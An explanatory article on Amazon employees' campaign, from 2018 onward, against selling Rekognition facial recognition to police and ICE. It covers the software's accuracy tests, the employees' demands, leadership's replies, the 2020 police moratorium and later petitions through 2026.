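# Amazon employees' 2018 campaign against selling Rekognition to police and ICE

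## What Rekognition does and which agencies Amazon offered it to

In June 2018 a group of Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, the company's founder and then its chief executive. They asked him to stop selling facial recognition to police and to stop hosting firms that served US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. Leadership refused, and some shareholders then sought similar changes by vote. The dispute involved two businesses run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm. One is Rekognition, a service that analyses images and video and can compare a face with a stored collection of faces. The other is the rental of computing and storage to other organisations.

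### How face comparison works

Amazon unveiled Rekognition in 2016. Its first marketing emphasized benign uses, such as identifying a dog as a golden retriever, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon met with ICE officials over facial-recognition system that could identify immigrants* (2018). Customers send pictures to Amazon's computers over the internet and pay for what they use, so a police force needs hardly any equipment of its own.

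AWS's *Rekognition face matching*, which covers the version current in October 2024, describes four steps in comparing faces. The software finds the part of the image that contains a face, then crops the head and turns it upright. It converts the cropped picture into a "face vector", a set of numbers representing the face. It then compares this vector with another and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. To identify an unknown face, the customer compares its vector with every vector in a collection. The customer has to build this collection, as Amazon supplies no faces for it.

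The customer also decides what counts as a match by setting a confidence threshold from 0 to 100%. The software lists the stored faces that score above the threshold, with the highest score first. If the customer doesn't set a threshold, the software uses 80%, which was still the default in August 2026 according to AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the manual page for such searches. Lowering the threshold catches more true matches but also lets in more false ones. AWS acknowledges in *The facts on facial recognition with artificial intelligence* that even a score of 99% does not guarantee that two pictures show the same person.

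The number of false matches depends as much on the size of the collection as on the threshold. If two different people pass the threshold with probability *p*, a search for someone who is not in a collection of *N* faces will produce *N* × *p* false matches on average. With an error rate of one in a million and a collection of 300,000 faces, roughly one in every three or four such searches will produce a false match.

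### The disclosure of May 2018 and the two known police customers

On 22 May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails and Amazon marketing material that its affiliates in three states had obtained, largely through public records requests. The ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology* quotes marketing in which Amazon called law enforcement a "common use case" and offered "person tracking" as an easy way to monitor people. Amazon advertised that Rekognition could recognise up to 100 people in one image and search databases of tens of millions of faces. It had also recommended Rekognition for police body camera footage, but removed that recommendation from its website after the ACLU objected.

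The emails show that Amazon worked more closely with these governments than an ordinary vendor would. Its staff advised the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, on how to deploy the service, asked it for ideas about new features and had it sign a nondisclosure agreement in return for a look at future plans. The county later cited that agreement when it withheld documents from the ACLU. Amazon promised the city of Orlando, Florida, free consulting. Neither government could produce records of a public discussion held before it acquired the service.

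The same day, the ACLU and several dozen other groups complained to Bezos, in a letter that Human Rights Watch also published, that Amazon put no meaningful limits on government use. Amazon replied that it required customers to obey the law and suspended those who abused its services, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon’s AI Facial Recognition for Police Draws Ire of ACLU*. This requirement restricted customers little, because no federal law governed facial recognition. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*, the number of government buyers was unknown, but police forces in California and Arizona had asked Washington County about Rekognition, as had several "fusion centers", which pool information between agencies. In January 2019 a larger coalition complained, in a letter published by Human Rights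 Watch (2019), that Amazon had refused to give members of Congress even basic information about its government customers.

Washington County became a customer in 2017. Chris Adzima, an analyst at the sheriff's office, had a working system in less than three weeks, and deputies could soon compare a picture from a shop camera, a phone or a social media page with more than 300,000 mugshots taken at the county jail since 2001. *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald, gives the fullest account of how they used it, based on two days its reporters spent with the office in March 2019. Uploading the first large batch of photographs cost the county about $700, and searches cost about $7 a month. In one case a detective used a hardware store's video to find a possible match for a woman who had left without paying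 for an $11.99 tank of welding gas; deputies arrested her three months later.

How much the system contributed to policing is unclear. Officials spoke of dozens of arrests, but deputies did not have to mention face searches in their reports, and a records request turned up only nine reports that did. Counts of the searches also differ. County emails put use at about 20 times a day, according to Quartz's *A county using Amazon's facial recognition AI*, whereas deputies told the Post they had logged a little over 1,000 searches in 2018, or about three a day.

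The county adopted its own policy on face searches only at the end of April 2018, more than a year after it began using the service, as Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) reported. The policy required a link to a crime and ruled out mass surveillance, with exceptions, and deputies had to find other evidence before charging anyone. But Adzima had removed the confidence scores from the screen. Deputies saw five possible matches after every search, however weak, because an empty result had made them wonder whether they had done something wrong. They could also search with an artist's sketch.

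While the other police customer known by name used Rekognition daily on still pictures, Orlando tried to pick people out of live video, the use that most alarmed the ACLU. According to an official statement quoted by the website Privacy SOS, the city wanted to learn whether the software could "reliably identify specific individuals as they come within view of specific cameras". The trial began in December 2017, lapsed in June 2018 amid public criticism and resumed that October. Amazon had spoken of footage from "cameras all over the city", but the police had equipped only eight cameras in public areas downtown, according to Bungalower's *Chief Rolon boxes Amazon facial recognition pilot program* (2019). Security Today's *Orlando Police Department Ends Facial Recognition Pilot Program With Amazon* (2019) reported that the city gave up in July 2019, after failing for 15 months to make the software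 work consistently with its cameras. The police chief said that his department could not spare the resources to finish the configuration and testing.

### ICE, the FBI and Palantir

Amazon was approaching federal agencies in the same months. In June 2018 its staff met ICE officials at an office of the consulting firm McKinsey in Redwood City, California. On 23 October, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, revealed the meeting in The Daily Beast's *Amazon Pushes ICE to Buy Its Face Recognition Surveillance Tech*, publishing emails it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

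On 15 June, about a week before the employees' letter, an Amazon salesperson wrote to ICE, thanking it for its interest and listing next steps. These included a workshop on a "big HSI problem", which the salesperson did not describe, and a briefing on Rekognition's video analysis. HSI is Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that investigates crimes; another branch, Enforcement and Removal Operations, carries out deportations. An Amazon official wrote that the company was "ready and willing to support" HSI's mission. On 31 July, after the employees had protested, an Amazon representative sent ICE the company's published response to an ACLU test of the software's accuracy. Amazon confirmed that it had discussed Rekognition at technology "boot camps" sponsored by McKinsey and had followed up with ICE afterwards.

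These emails document a sales effort and some interest from ICE, but not a sale. ICE stated in October 2018 that public procurement data contained no contract with Amazon for the service. Guliani (2018), writing for the ACLU in *Amazon Met With ICE Officials to Market Its Facial Recognition Product*, noted that the agency had not disclosed whether it intended to buy. The record is incomplete because ICE released no emails from its own staff to Amazon and declined to search the files of its deportation branch. The separation between that branch and HSI may also matter less than it seems, since an ICE spokesperson said that deportation officers may have access to resources that HSI acquires.

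The FBI began a trial of Rekognition in early 2018 to sift the surveillance video it collects during investigations, according to Defense One's *The FBI is Trying Amazon’s Facial-Recognition Software* (2019). Christine Halvorsen, a deputy assistant director for counterterrorism, made the case for it at an AWS conference in November 2018. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, eight agents and analysts per shift had worked around the clock for three weeks, looking for the gunman in video footage. She estimated that Rekognition could have done the work in 24 hours. The FBI did not answer questions about how it was using the service.

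Amazon offered ICE its own analytical tool, Rekognition, but it was also connected to the agency by renting out the servers for a product made by Palantir, a data analysis company. The product was a case management system in which HSI agents assemble records about people. By August 2018 contractors were moving it onto AWS, according to Mijente's *Who's Behind ICE?*, a report commissioned by immigrant rights groups. Deportation officers had also used the system in a 2017 operation described in The Intercept's *Peter Thiel's Palantir Was Used to Bust Hundreds of Relatives* (2019).

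### The accuracy tests of 2018 and 2019

In July 2018 the ACLU ran a $12.33 test of Rekognition, using it roughly as a sheriff's office might. It built a collection of 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs and searched it for the faces of all 535 members of Congress, leaving the confidence threshold at the default of 80%. The ACLU lawyer Snow (2018) reported in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that Rekognition returned 28 matches, all of them false.

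The software made 28 errors in 535 searches, a rate of 5.2%. Those searches involved about 13.4 million comparisons between pairs of faces, so it erred about twice per million comparisons. The rate per search is the one that matters to a person whose picture is searched, and it rises with the size of the collection. At the same rate per comparison, a search of Washington County's 300,000 mugshots would return 0.6 false matches on average.

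The errors also disproportionately affected people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress but nearly 40% of the false matches. Roughly one in ten members of colour was falsely matched, compared with one in 25 other members. Twenty-eight false matches are too few to estimate the ratio between these rates precisely.

Amazon objected to the test's 80% confidence threshold. A spokesperson said on 26 July that 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that the company guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). A day later, AWS general manager Wood recommended 99% for police in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), adding that officers almost always use the results only to narrow the field before a human review. Amazon repeated the test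 with a larger set of photographs and reported no false matches.

The objection is reasonable as a point about the software, since a stricter threshold removes false matches, but it was weaker as a description of police practice. The ACLU of Northern California pointed out in *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* that Amazon and Washington County had together published instructions in June 2017 for searching arrest photographs with the threshold at 85%. The 99% figure was advice. No public term of service required police to follow it, and the county's deputies could not have followed it because they saw no scores. The ACLU did not measure how often a detective would fail to catch a false match and it would lead to a wrongful arrest. In the spring of 2019, both deputies and public defenders in Washington County said that nobody had yet challenged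 an arrest on the ground of a mistaken match.

In January 2019 academic researchers published an audit of Rekognition's errors by sex and skin colour, which added to the evidence that it performed worse on darker-skinned faces. Amazon replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that the researchers had used an outdated version and had tested the feature that guesses attributes such as gender, not the one that matches faces. Amazon also said its own test on more than 12,000 images had found no significant difference between ethnic groups.

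Amazon has since replaced the versions of the software that produced these results. By October 2024, four years after it suspended police use of face matching, the company could cite an outside test by the laboratory iBeta. The test used sharp, well-lit pictures and a threshold of 95. In the demographic group with the highest error rate of the six, the software wrongly matched about 1.2 in every million pairs of different people. Even at that rate, a collection of 300,000 faces would produce about one false match for every three searches.

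## The employees' letter of June 2018 and the later petitions

On 21 June 2018, a month after the ACLU's disclosure, a group of Amazon employees sent their letter to Bezos. They also posted it on an internal company wiki, according to Police Magazine's *Anonymous Amazon Employee Publishes Op-Ed Opposing Sale of Facial Recognition Tech* (2018). Business Insider learned that more than 100 people had signed, some of them senior engineers. Days earlier, the ACLU and its partners had delivered to Amazon a petition with over 150,000 signatures and a letter from shareholders.

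### The argument of the letter

The employees began with the ACLU's disclosure that Amazon was selling Rekognition to police. They saw no need to wait and see how police would use it. Citing the militarisation of police, the "renewed targeting of Black activists" and a growing deportation force, they predicted that Rekognition would serve "the surveillance state" and harm the most marginalised people. The signers gave no example of police misusing the software, and they did not argue that it was inaccurate, since the ACLU ran its test on members of Congress only a month later.

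The employees then wrote that Palantir ran on AWS and that ICE relied on Palantir for detention and deportation. At the time, US authorities were taking children from their parents at the border under the Trump administration's "zero-tolerance" policy. The employees wrote that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to which ICE belongs, had sent nearly 2,000 children to mass detention centres since 19 April, against the guidelines of the UN Refugee Agency. They considered Amazon "implicated" because it supplied infrastructure and services that enabled ICE and DHS, but they did not claim that anyone had used Palantir's software to separate families.

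That charge depends on how much responsibility a supplier bears for what its customers, and their customers, do. The employees answered by comparing Amazon to IBM. They wrote that IBM's systems had helped Hitler in the 1940s, that IBM took no responsibility, and that by the time people understood its role "it was too late". Because IBM sold data-processing equipment, the example supports holding the maker of a general-purpose machine responsible for a government's use of it, and it also supports acting early. It is much weaker evidence that the harms were comparable, and the employees offered no argument on that point.

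The employees also claimed "a choice in what we build, and a say in how it is used". Amazon could give engineers a choice by letting them refuse assignments that troubled them, and still sell to whomever it liked. But a say in how customers use the product would give staff some influence over which customers Amazon accepts, a decision that belonged to management. The signers rejected the idea that shareholder value alone should settle such questions, calling it "a race to the bottom".

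### The three demands

Gizmodo, which published the full text, reproduced three demands. The employees asked Amazon to:

1. end its sales of facial recognition to police and other law enforcement agencies;
2. cut Palantir off from its infrastructure, along with any other partners "who enable ICE";
3. adopt transparency and accountability measures, including a list of the law enforcement agencies, and the companies supporting them, that use Amazon services, with an account of how they use them.

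Raising the confidence threshold or improving the software would not have met the first demand, because the employees objected to the sale itself. Meeting the third would have supplied information that the ACLU and members of Congress were also seeking. Although the employees wanted a say, they asked for particular outcomes, and none of the three demands would have given them a part in later decisions.

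The second demand was the most far-reaching. Dropping a contract with an agency stops one sale, whereas removing a customer from a cloud service takes away the servers that run its products, including those unrelated to the agency in dispute. Moving to another provider is possible but difficult. An AWS cybersecurity engineer who spoke anonymously in Logic's *Inside the Whale* (2020) said of the company's approach, "we make it easy to migrate and difficult to leave". Removal also requires the provider to judge a customer by what the customer's own clients do. If Amazon had accepted the demand in full, it would have had to make that judgment about every partner that did business with ICE.

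Executives at Google and Microsoft had avoided the question by separating routine cloud services, which they would sell even to ethically questionable customers, from technology made for a purpose that could cause harm. Amazon's employees rejected that separation and asked the company to remove a particular customer from its cloud platform. Gizmodo thought theirs was the first letter in which tech workers had gone beyond the cancellation of a contract to make such a demand. Microsoft employees had come close to this two days earlier, in a letter that Gizmodo also reported. They asked their company to cancel its contracts with ICE and "with other clients who directly enable ICE", but did not name those other clients.

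### The signatures and the article of October 2018

By mid-October more than 450 employees had signed the letter. That was fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 500,000 people Amazon employed in 2018, but most of them packed, moved and delivered goods. The engineer in Logic estimated in 2020 that Amazon had about 80,000 corporate employees, which would make the signers about 0.6% of that group. The share in 2018 may have been somewhat higher if the corporate staff was smaller then.

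On 16 October an anonymous employee made the group's case in an article on Medium, whose editors said they had verified the author's identity, according to KTVB. ChannelNews' *Facial Recognition Tech Unethical, 450 Amazon Staffers Claim* quotes the employee as writing that Amazon was selling a system for "dangerous mass surveillance right now". The employee rejected the idea that the danger lay in the future or with another company. The article also criticised Bezos for suggesting on stage that society would develop an "immune response" to misused technology, instead of explaining what Amazon would do to prevent the misuse.

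The article added an objection that the June letter had lacked. The employee called Amazon's product "a flawed technology that reinforces existing bias". By then the ACLU had published its test. Amazon could answer a complaint about errors by improving the software, but more accurate software would also be better at tracking people, which would strengthen the objection about surveillance.

In an interview that accompanied the article, the employee described leadership's reaction to the letter as "radio silence". Business Insider reported no official response and no apparent change in how Amazon marketed Rekognition.

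### The Palantir protest of July 2019

The campaign returned to Palantir the following summer, amid reports of overcrowded detention centres and threats of new deportations. On 11 July 2019, according to the database Collective Action in Tech, employees sent a new letter to internal mailing lists, including one called We Won't Build It. BuzzFeed News published the text in *Amazon Said The Government Should Decide Whether It Can Sell Tech*. By then, more than 500 people had signed the 2018 letter.

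The employees, who had argued from conscience and history in 2018, now argued from Amazon's own rules. AWS's terms of service let it suspend or cut off a customer's account, and its acceptable use policy named activities "that violate the rights of others" or that may harm others or Amazon's reputation. The employees argued that Palantir met both descriptions because it enabled ICE to violate people's rights and hosting it brought Amazon bad publicity. They cited a 2016 court disclosure according to which ICE's deportation branch used Palantir's systems to gather information for its cases. They also argued that AWS had set a precedent when it removed WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, on the ground that it might be endangering innocent people.

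The appeal to AWS's own terms was a better argument than the comparison with IBM, because Amazon could have acted on it without adopting any new principle. But WikiLeaks itself published the documents at issue, whereas a government agency, not Palantir, carried out the detentions and deportations. The employees addressed this difference by treating direct collaboration with ICE as a violation in itself, which the words they quoted do not plainly say. They could fairly write that AWS was "choosing not to enforce" its terms, but the policy allowed AWS to remove a customer without requiring it to.

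The employees also criticized Amazon using its own management slogan "Ownership", which tells staff never to say that something is not their job. They wrote that passing on responsibility for the effects of their work was not ownership.

Amazon took no position on Palantir. It told BuzzFeed News that companies and governments should use technology "responsibly and lawfully", and that governments needed to clarify which uses of AI were acceptable. Employees disagreed about the letter. Some replied that they did not oppose sales to law enforcement in general, and others that they supported ICE's mission of enforcing immigration law.

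On the day of the letter, activists repeatedly interrupted a talk by Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, at an AWS conference in New York, and a tech worker led one of the interruptions, according to Packt Hub. At the end of July the employees opened a Twitter account, where they repeated the comparison with IBM, and supporters at Google put the number of signers at 600. In August an anonymous group of workers at Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, called on Amazon to stop all business with Palantir, according to The Hill's *Whole Foods workers denounce Amazon ties to ICE*.

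### Google, Microsoft and the weakness of organising at Amazon

A protest at Google had encouraged Amazon's employees. In the spring of 2018 more than 4,000 people at Google opposed Project Maven, a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, according to LittleSis, a database of corporate and political ties. Someone at the company also leaked emails that revealed how much military work its managers hoped to win. In June the head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract, and the company published principles for its use of AI. Gizmodo called this a success for the protesters, and the order of events supports that view. But Google was letting only one pilot contract lapse, and it said it would keep working with the government in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

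Microsoft is the closer parallel. On 19 June more than 100 of its employees signed an open letter against the company's contract with ICE, after a months-old blog post about that work resurfaced. GeekWire reported that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the border policy "cruel and abusive" but said Microsoft's technology was not helping to separate families. It supplied email, calendars and other routine services. Nadella kept the contract (Bach, 2018, *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation*).

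Google's managers faced about nine times as many objectors as Amazon's did in October 2018, which may help explain why they gave in. The contracts also differed, and it would have been easier to let a pilot project end than to expel a customer. Three companies are too few to separate the effect of the contracts from that of the number of objectors.

The engineer in Logic offered several reasons why so few people at Amazon took part. Its internal communication tools were among the worst at any large company, with no central place to find a discussion and no internal social network. The engineer thought this was because managers saw no business benefit in employees talking to each other, not because they deliberately kept them apart. Employees also feared losing their jobs. An engineer who left Amazon in Seattle had few options besides Microsoft, whereas a good engineer who left Google could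 choose among dozens of employers in Silicon Valley. Amazon's staff were also more likely to have families, the engineer said, and few people would risk a job for a campaign that was unlikely to succeed. According to the engineer, fewer than 2,000 corporate employees had ever joined discussions about organising.

These are the impressions of one engineer who was not an organiser. The engineer had signed none of the employees' climate letters, doubted that they accomplished anything, and thought it "ludicrous" to place hope in corporate staff. The climate campaign also suggests that poor tools and a thin job market are not the whole explanation. Both groups used the same tools and faced the same job market, but by July 2019 thousands of Amazon employees had signed a climate petition, while the letter on police and ICE had a little over 500 signatures. The engineer said it was easy to find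 colleagues who cared about global warming, which may explain more of the difference. Work for police and immigration agencies divided the staff, as the replies to the Palantir letter had shown.

### The open letter of 2025 and the petition of November 2026

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice next brought the demands of 2018 before a large number of employees. In late November 2025 it published an open letter on AI to Andy Jassy, by then Amazon's chief executive, and his senior team. More than 1,000 employees signed within days, and 1,235 had signed by April 2026. The group listed the signers by job title, without names, and they included principal engineers, warehouse staff and delivery drivers. Amazon then employed about 1.53 million people, 350,000 of them in corporate jobs, according to *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025). The signers made up about 0.08%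 of the workforce, close to the share that had signed the 2018 letter by October of that year.

The signers made three demands. The first concerned clean energy for data centres. The second, which was not in the 2018 letter, was for working groups of non-managers across the company, with "significant ownership" over how, or whether, AI should be used in their parts of the business. The groups would also help decide how Amazon carried out layoffs related to AI. This proposal gave "a say" a concrete form, though the signers did not specify whether a group could block a sale to a government customer. The third demand was "No AI for violence, surveillance, or mass deportation", and the signers again named Palantir and DHS as AWS customers.

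An Amazon spokesperson told Paoli that the charge of abandoning its climate goals was "categorically false" and, on job cuts, referred to a memo by the company's head of human resources. Neither answer addressed surveillance, deportation or the working groups.

Speaking out still carried risks in 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Workers Say Data Center Testimony Prompted HR Calls* (2026), Amazon's human resources staff questioned three members of the climate group that June and warned them of possible discipline after they testified in Seattle in favour of regulating data centres. Amazon said it was checking whether they had spoken as its representatives.

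Facial recognition became the main issue again in November 2026, after The Guardian reported that Israel's military had used Rekognition on photographs of Palestinians. The group Amazon Worker Intifada started one petition for employees and another for the public. The group asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to Israel, to investigate how customers including the Israeli government and ICE were using Rekognition, and to protect workers who discussed the report or the petition on company platforms. By 20 November, four days after the report, 248 workers had signed, according to *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition* (Saunders, 2026), an article on the activist news site Through the Static.

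The demand for protection came after Amazon fired one of the organisers, the software engineer Ahmed Shahrour, in October 2025. His supporters say in the online petition *Amazon: End your Collaboration in Genocide* that Amazon fired him because he had sent executives and colleagues a statement against its cloud contract with the Israeli government and military. Shahrour told Saunders that workers had delivered the group's demands three times before, with 500 signatures in May 2021, 300 that October and 1,700 in 2023, and that Amazon "did nothing" each time. He hoped that pressure would work now because the workers were better organised and because Amazon had paused police use of Rekognition during the protests of 2020.

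Saunders reported no reply from Amazon to the new petition. However, AWS had responded to the Guardian's findings by saying it had no "visibility" into the work customers run in its cloud, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*. If so, AWS could not carry out the investigation the workers wanted from its own systems alone. It would have to question its customers or rely on outside evidence, as the employees did in 2019 when they cited a court disclosure about Palantir.

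## How Amazon's leadership answered

On 15 October 2018, almost four months after the employees' letter, Bezos spoke at WIRED25, Wired magazine's 25th-anniversary event in San Francisco. He defended selling technology to the US Department of Defense and said that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the department. At a staff meeting three weeks later, he passed a question about facial recognition to a subordinate.

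### Bezos on the Pentagon

At WIRED25, Bezos said it made no sense to him that companies would decline military work, the trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported. *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets* (Vanian, 2018) reports that he acknowledged some people were "conflicted about this". But he said one job of a senior leadership team was to "make the right decision, even when it's unpopular".

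The Pentagon was then preparing to award a single company a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over as long as ten years. *Amazon Will ‘Continue to Support’ Defense Department, Jeff Bezos Says* (Soper, 2018) reported that most observers considered AWS the favourite. Google had left the competition a week earlier, saying that it lacked some of the certifications and that the contract did not fit its new AI principles. Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, had also just won a $500 million Air Force contract. Bezos therefore had a large commercial interest in the position he took, though he may well have believed it anyway.

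In the remarks that reporters quoted, Jeff Bezos spoke about the military, not police or ICE. On immigration he was more liberal than the government his company served, saying of people who wanted to enter the country, "I'd let them in if it were me." His argument about national defence does not apply to a county sheriff who searches mugshots. His view of the role of senior leaders is relevant to police contracts, but it only establishes who decides, so a chief executive could cite it just as well for turning down a profitable one.

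Bezos's remark about society's "immune response", which the anonymous employee attacked on Medium the next day, answered a question about social media's part in identity politics and tribalism, according to Quartz's *Wired has always embraced the future*. Bezos replied that people had also used books to build fascist empires, and that society eventually develops a response to the bad uses of a new technology. The employee stretched the remark only slightly by applying it to Rekognition, since Bezos had stated it as a general rule. He had also worried aloud that some of these technologies would help autocratic regimes "enforce their will", as Business Insider India's *Jeff Bezos* (2018) reported. The employees feared something similar from Rekognition, but they wanted Amazon to act before the harm occurred.

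Bezos returned to the subject of military work in December 2019 at the Reagan National Defense Forum. By then Amazon had lost the cloud contract to Microsoft and was contesting the award. He said people were entitled to their opinions, but it was "the job of a senior leadership team to say no", according to Defense One's *Amazon’s Bezos Hits Silicon Valley For Not Working With Pentagon* (2019). Mehta, who covered the forum for Defense News, reported him saying that leaders should tell employees they understand these are emotional issues and that "we don't have to agree on everything", and then go ahead with supporting the Defense Department.

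### The staff meeting of 8 November 2018

Amazon's leaders addressed Rekognition directly at a company-wide meeting on 8 November 2018, about two weeks after The Daily Beast published the emails between Amazon and ICE. BuzzFeed News published a transcript in *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*. The leaders were asked what Amazon was doing about employees' and civil rights groups' concerns over selling facial recognition to "government and police organizations, including ICE". Bezos passed the question to Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, who answered it.

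Jassy said that a company with more than 500,000 employees would contain a wide range of opinions, "which is great". As examples of the good Rekognition did, he cited its use against human trafficking and theft, in reuniting missing children with their parents, and in education. He said that any technology could be misused, and that people had done plenty of evil with computers and servers, but nobody would want to be without them. Customers who broke AWS's terms of service would lose access, he said, including any that Amazon found to be violating people's constitutional rights. He added that in a democracy it was often the government's role to help specify the rules, and that Amazon would follow them.

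The comparison with computers is fair for most of what AWS rents out. It is less convincing for a face search that Amazon had marketed to police in particular, because the company could refuse that one use and keep selling everything else. The signers objected to police surveillance and deportation, not to finding missing children, so Jassy's examples did not address their complaint. He also did not mention ICE.

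He also announced nothing new, although the question was what Amazon was doing. He pointed to the existing terms of service as the safeguard, but gave no example of a customer that had lost access for breaking them. An employee later told BuzzFeed News anonymously that it was "hard to trust that harm and abuse can be prevented" if enforcement was only "post-mortem". Ending a police force's access does not help a person it has already wrongly arrested. Terms of service can deter misuse, but only if customers expect Amazon to find out about it.

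The same employee objected to leadership answering at a meeting, saying that this gave staff no way to hold leaders responsible and that a letter or email to everyone would have contained a more concrete statement. Staff can quote a written policy back to management and notice when it changes. They had Jassy's exact words only because somebody leaked the transcript.

### Who took part in the decision

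Bezos, Jassy and the company's spokespeople gave Amazon's position, and Wood, the AWS general manager, defended the software's accuracy. No account of the dispute mentions a staff vote or a committee with employee members, and no written reply to the letter's signers has become public. The record does not show which executives discussed the letter, whether anyone at AWS proposed limits on police sales, or whether Bezos considered the Palantir and Rekognition demands separately.

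Amazon wrote in its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders that in early 2020 it had consulted law enforcement customers, civil society groups and others as it strengthened the legal terms for Rekognition.

Amazon's leaders also did not provide the list of government customers that employees had demanded. Two years after the letter, SiliconANGLE (2020) noted that AWS had never said how many police departments used Rekognition. Without that information, employees could not judge how well the terms of service worked.

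### Should employees have a say?

The main argument for leaving such decisions to executives is accountability. Unlike petition signers, executives answer to a board, shareholders and the courts for what the company sells. The 450 employees who had signed by October 2018 were also self-selected and could not speak for the whole workforce, and some of their colleagues supported ICE's mission. Customers, including organisations the signers admired, would find it hard to rely on a cloud provider that dropped clients whenever enough employees objected.

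There is also a democratic argument that voters elect the governments that run police forces, border agencies and armies, so a company that refuses to serve those governments puts its own judgment in place of the voters'. Defence officials and contractors made this argument most forcefully about the military. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, said that Google's withdrawal from Project Maven would put lives at risk. Phebe Novakovic, the chief executive of the arms maker General Dynamics, argued that technology companies owed their freedom and stability to the country they were declining to help.

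The democratic argument for police use of Rekognition in 2018 was weaker than it sounds. Voters had hardly had a say, since neither of the two known police customers could point to a public discussion beforehand. Jassy appealed to government rules that did not yet exist, and Amazon kept selling Rekognition in the meantime.

Engineers can claim to know things that executives need to hear, such as how a system fails and what a customer could make it do. At WIRED25, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that his company was cautious about military work partly because senior AI specialists shared the protesters' concern. Employees also have less to gain from any one sale than the executives who seek the contract. The people whose faces police search are usually neither customers nor shareholders, so they have no say in the company. When no law addresses a harmful sale, an objection from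 the staff may be one of the few things that can stop it.

This is a good case for hearing employees early and telling them who the customers are, but a weaker case for giving them a veto. Amazon's employees are not elected either, and a different majority of them could use a veto to expand sales to ICE or to drop a customer the signers wanted to keep. The accountability argument supports leaving the final decision with executives, but it doesn't justify withholding a written answer. It is also stronger if the people executives answer to know what the company has sold.

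### The 2020 moratorium

On 10 June 2020 Amazon stopped police use of Rekognition for a year. Its two-paragraph announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, gives one reason: Congress appeared ready to regulate facial recognition, and a year might give it enough time to do so. Amazon said it would still let organisations such as Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Marinus Analytics use Rekognition to help rescue trafficking victims and find missing children.

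The announced moratorium covered "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology", but the contract wording was narrower. According to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*, an archived copy of the terms of service from 24 June did not mention the moratorium. By 26 June the terms included it, but only for police use in criminal investigations.

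On 18 May 2021 Amazon indefinitely extended its pause on police use of Rekognition (ACLU, 2021). Computer Weekly noted that the company gave no explanation. The pause was meant to give Congress time to pass rules, but Congress had not passed them.

The moratorium was still in force in the service terms of AWS (2026), last updated on 11 May. It covers police departments' use of the face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations". Police may still use the feature to identify or locate missing persons, and the moratorium does not cover Rekognition's other functions, such as recognising objects in video.

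The same terms also contain rules for law enforcement agencies that do use face comparison in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on a match in a way that could affect civil liberties.
- An agency may not keep a particular person under sustained surveillance without an independent review, such as a court order, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm.
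- It must tell the public how it uses facial recognition.

These rules would apply to almost nothing if the moratorium covered every law enforcement agency. Either AWS is keeping them for when it lifts the moratorium, or it thinks the moratorium does not cover some agencies. The section defines a "law enforcement agency" as a government body whose main purpose is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution, but it does not define a "police department".

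### The FBI, the Marshals and ICE

This gap became important in January 2024, when FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported an entry in the Justice Department's public list of AI systems. The FBI was starting "Project Tyr", which would adapt Rekognition to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in lawfully acquired images and videos. The entry did not mention facial recognition, and the department would not say whether the FBI had access to it. It also did not say whether the project continued the 2018 trial.

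Amazon replied that any suggestion that it had relaxed the moratorium was false, and that Rekognition had many functions unrelated to comparing faces. The disclosure is consistent with both points and is not evidence of a breach. But Computer Weekly had also asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies, whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from using the face functions, and whether local police could access them through the FBI. Amazon did not directly answer any of these questions in the reply that Computer Weekly printed. Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told FedScoop that the trouble with trusting a company's promise was that the company could decide what the promise meant.

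Later disclosures have not settled the matter. The FBI's list for 2025 included several tools that suggest facial matches as investigative leads, but it named almost none of the vendors of its high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. The US Marshals Service, a federal agency that holds and transports prisoners, disclosed that it was considering using Rekognition to compare new prisoners' faces with those already in its records, to avoid creating duplicate files. AWS did not comment on whether the moratorium allowed this, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. On a plain reading it does, because the Marshals are not a police department and checking for duplicate records is not a criminal investigation.

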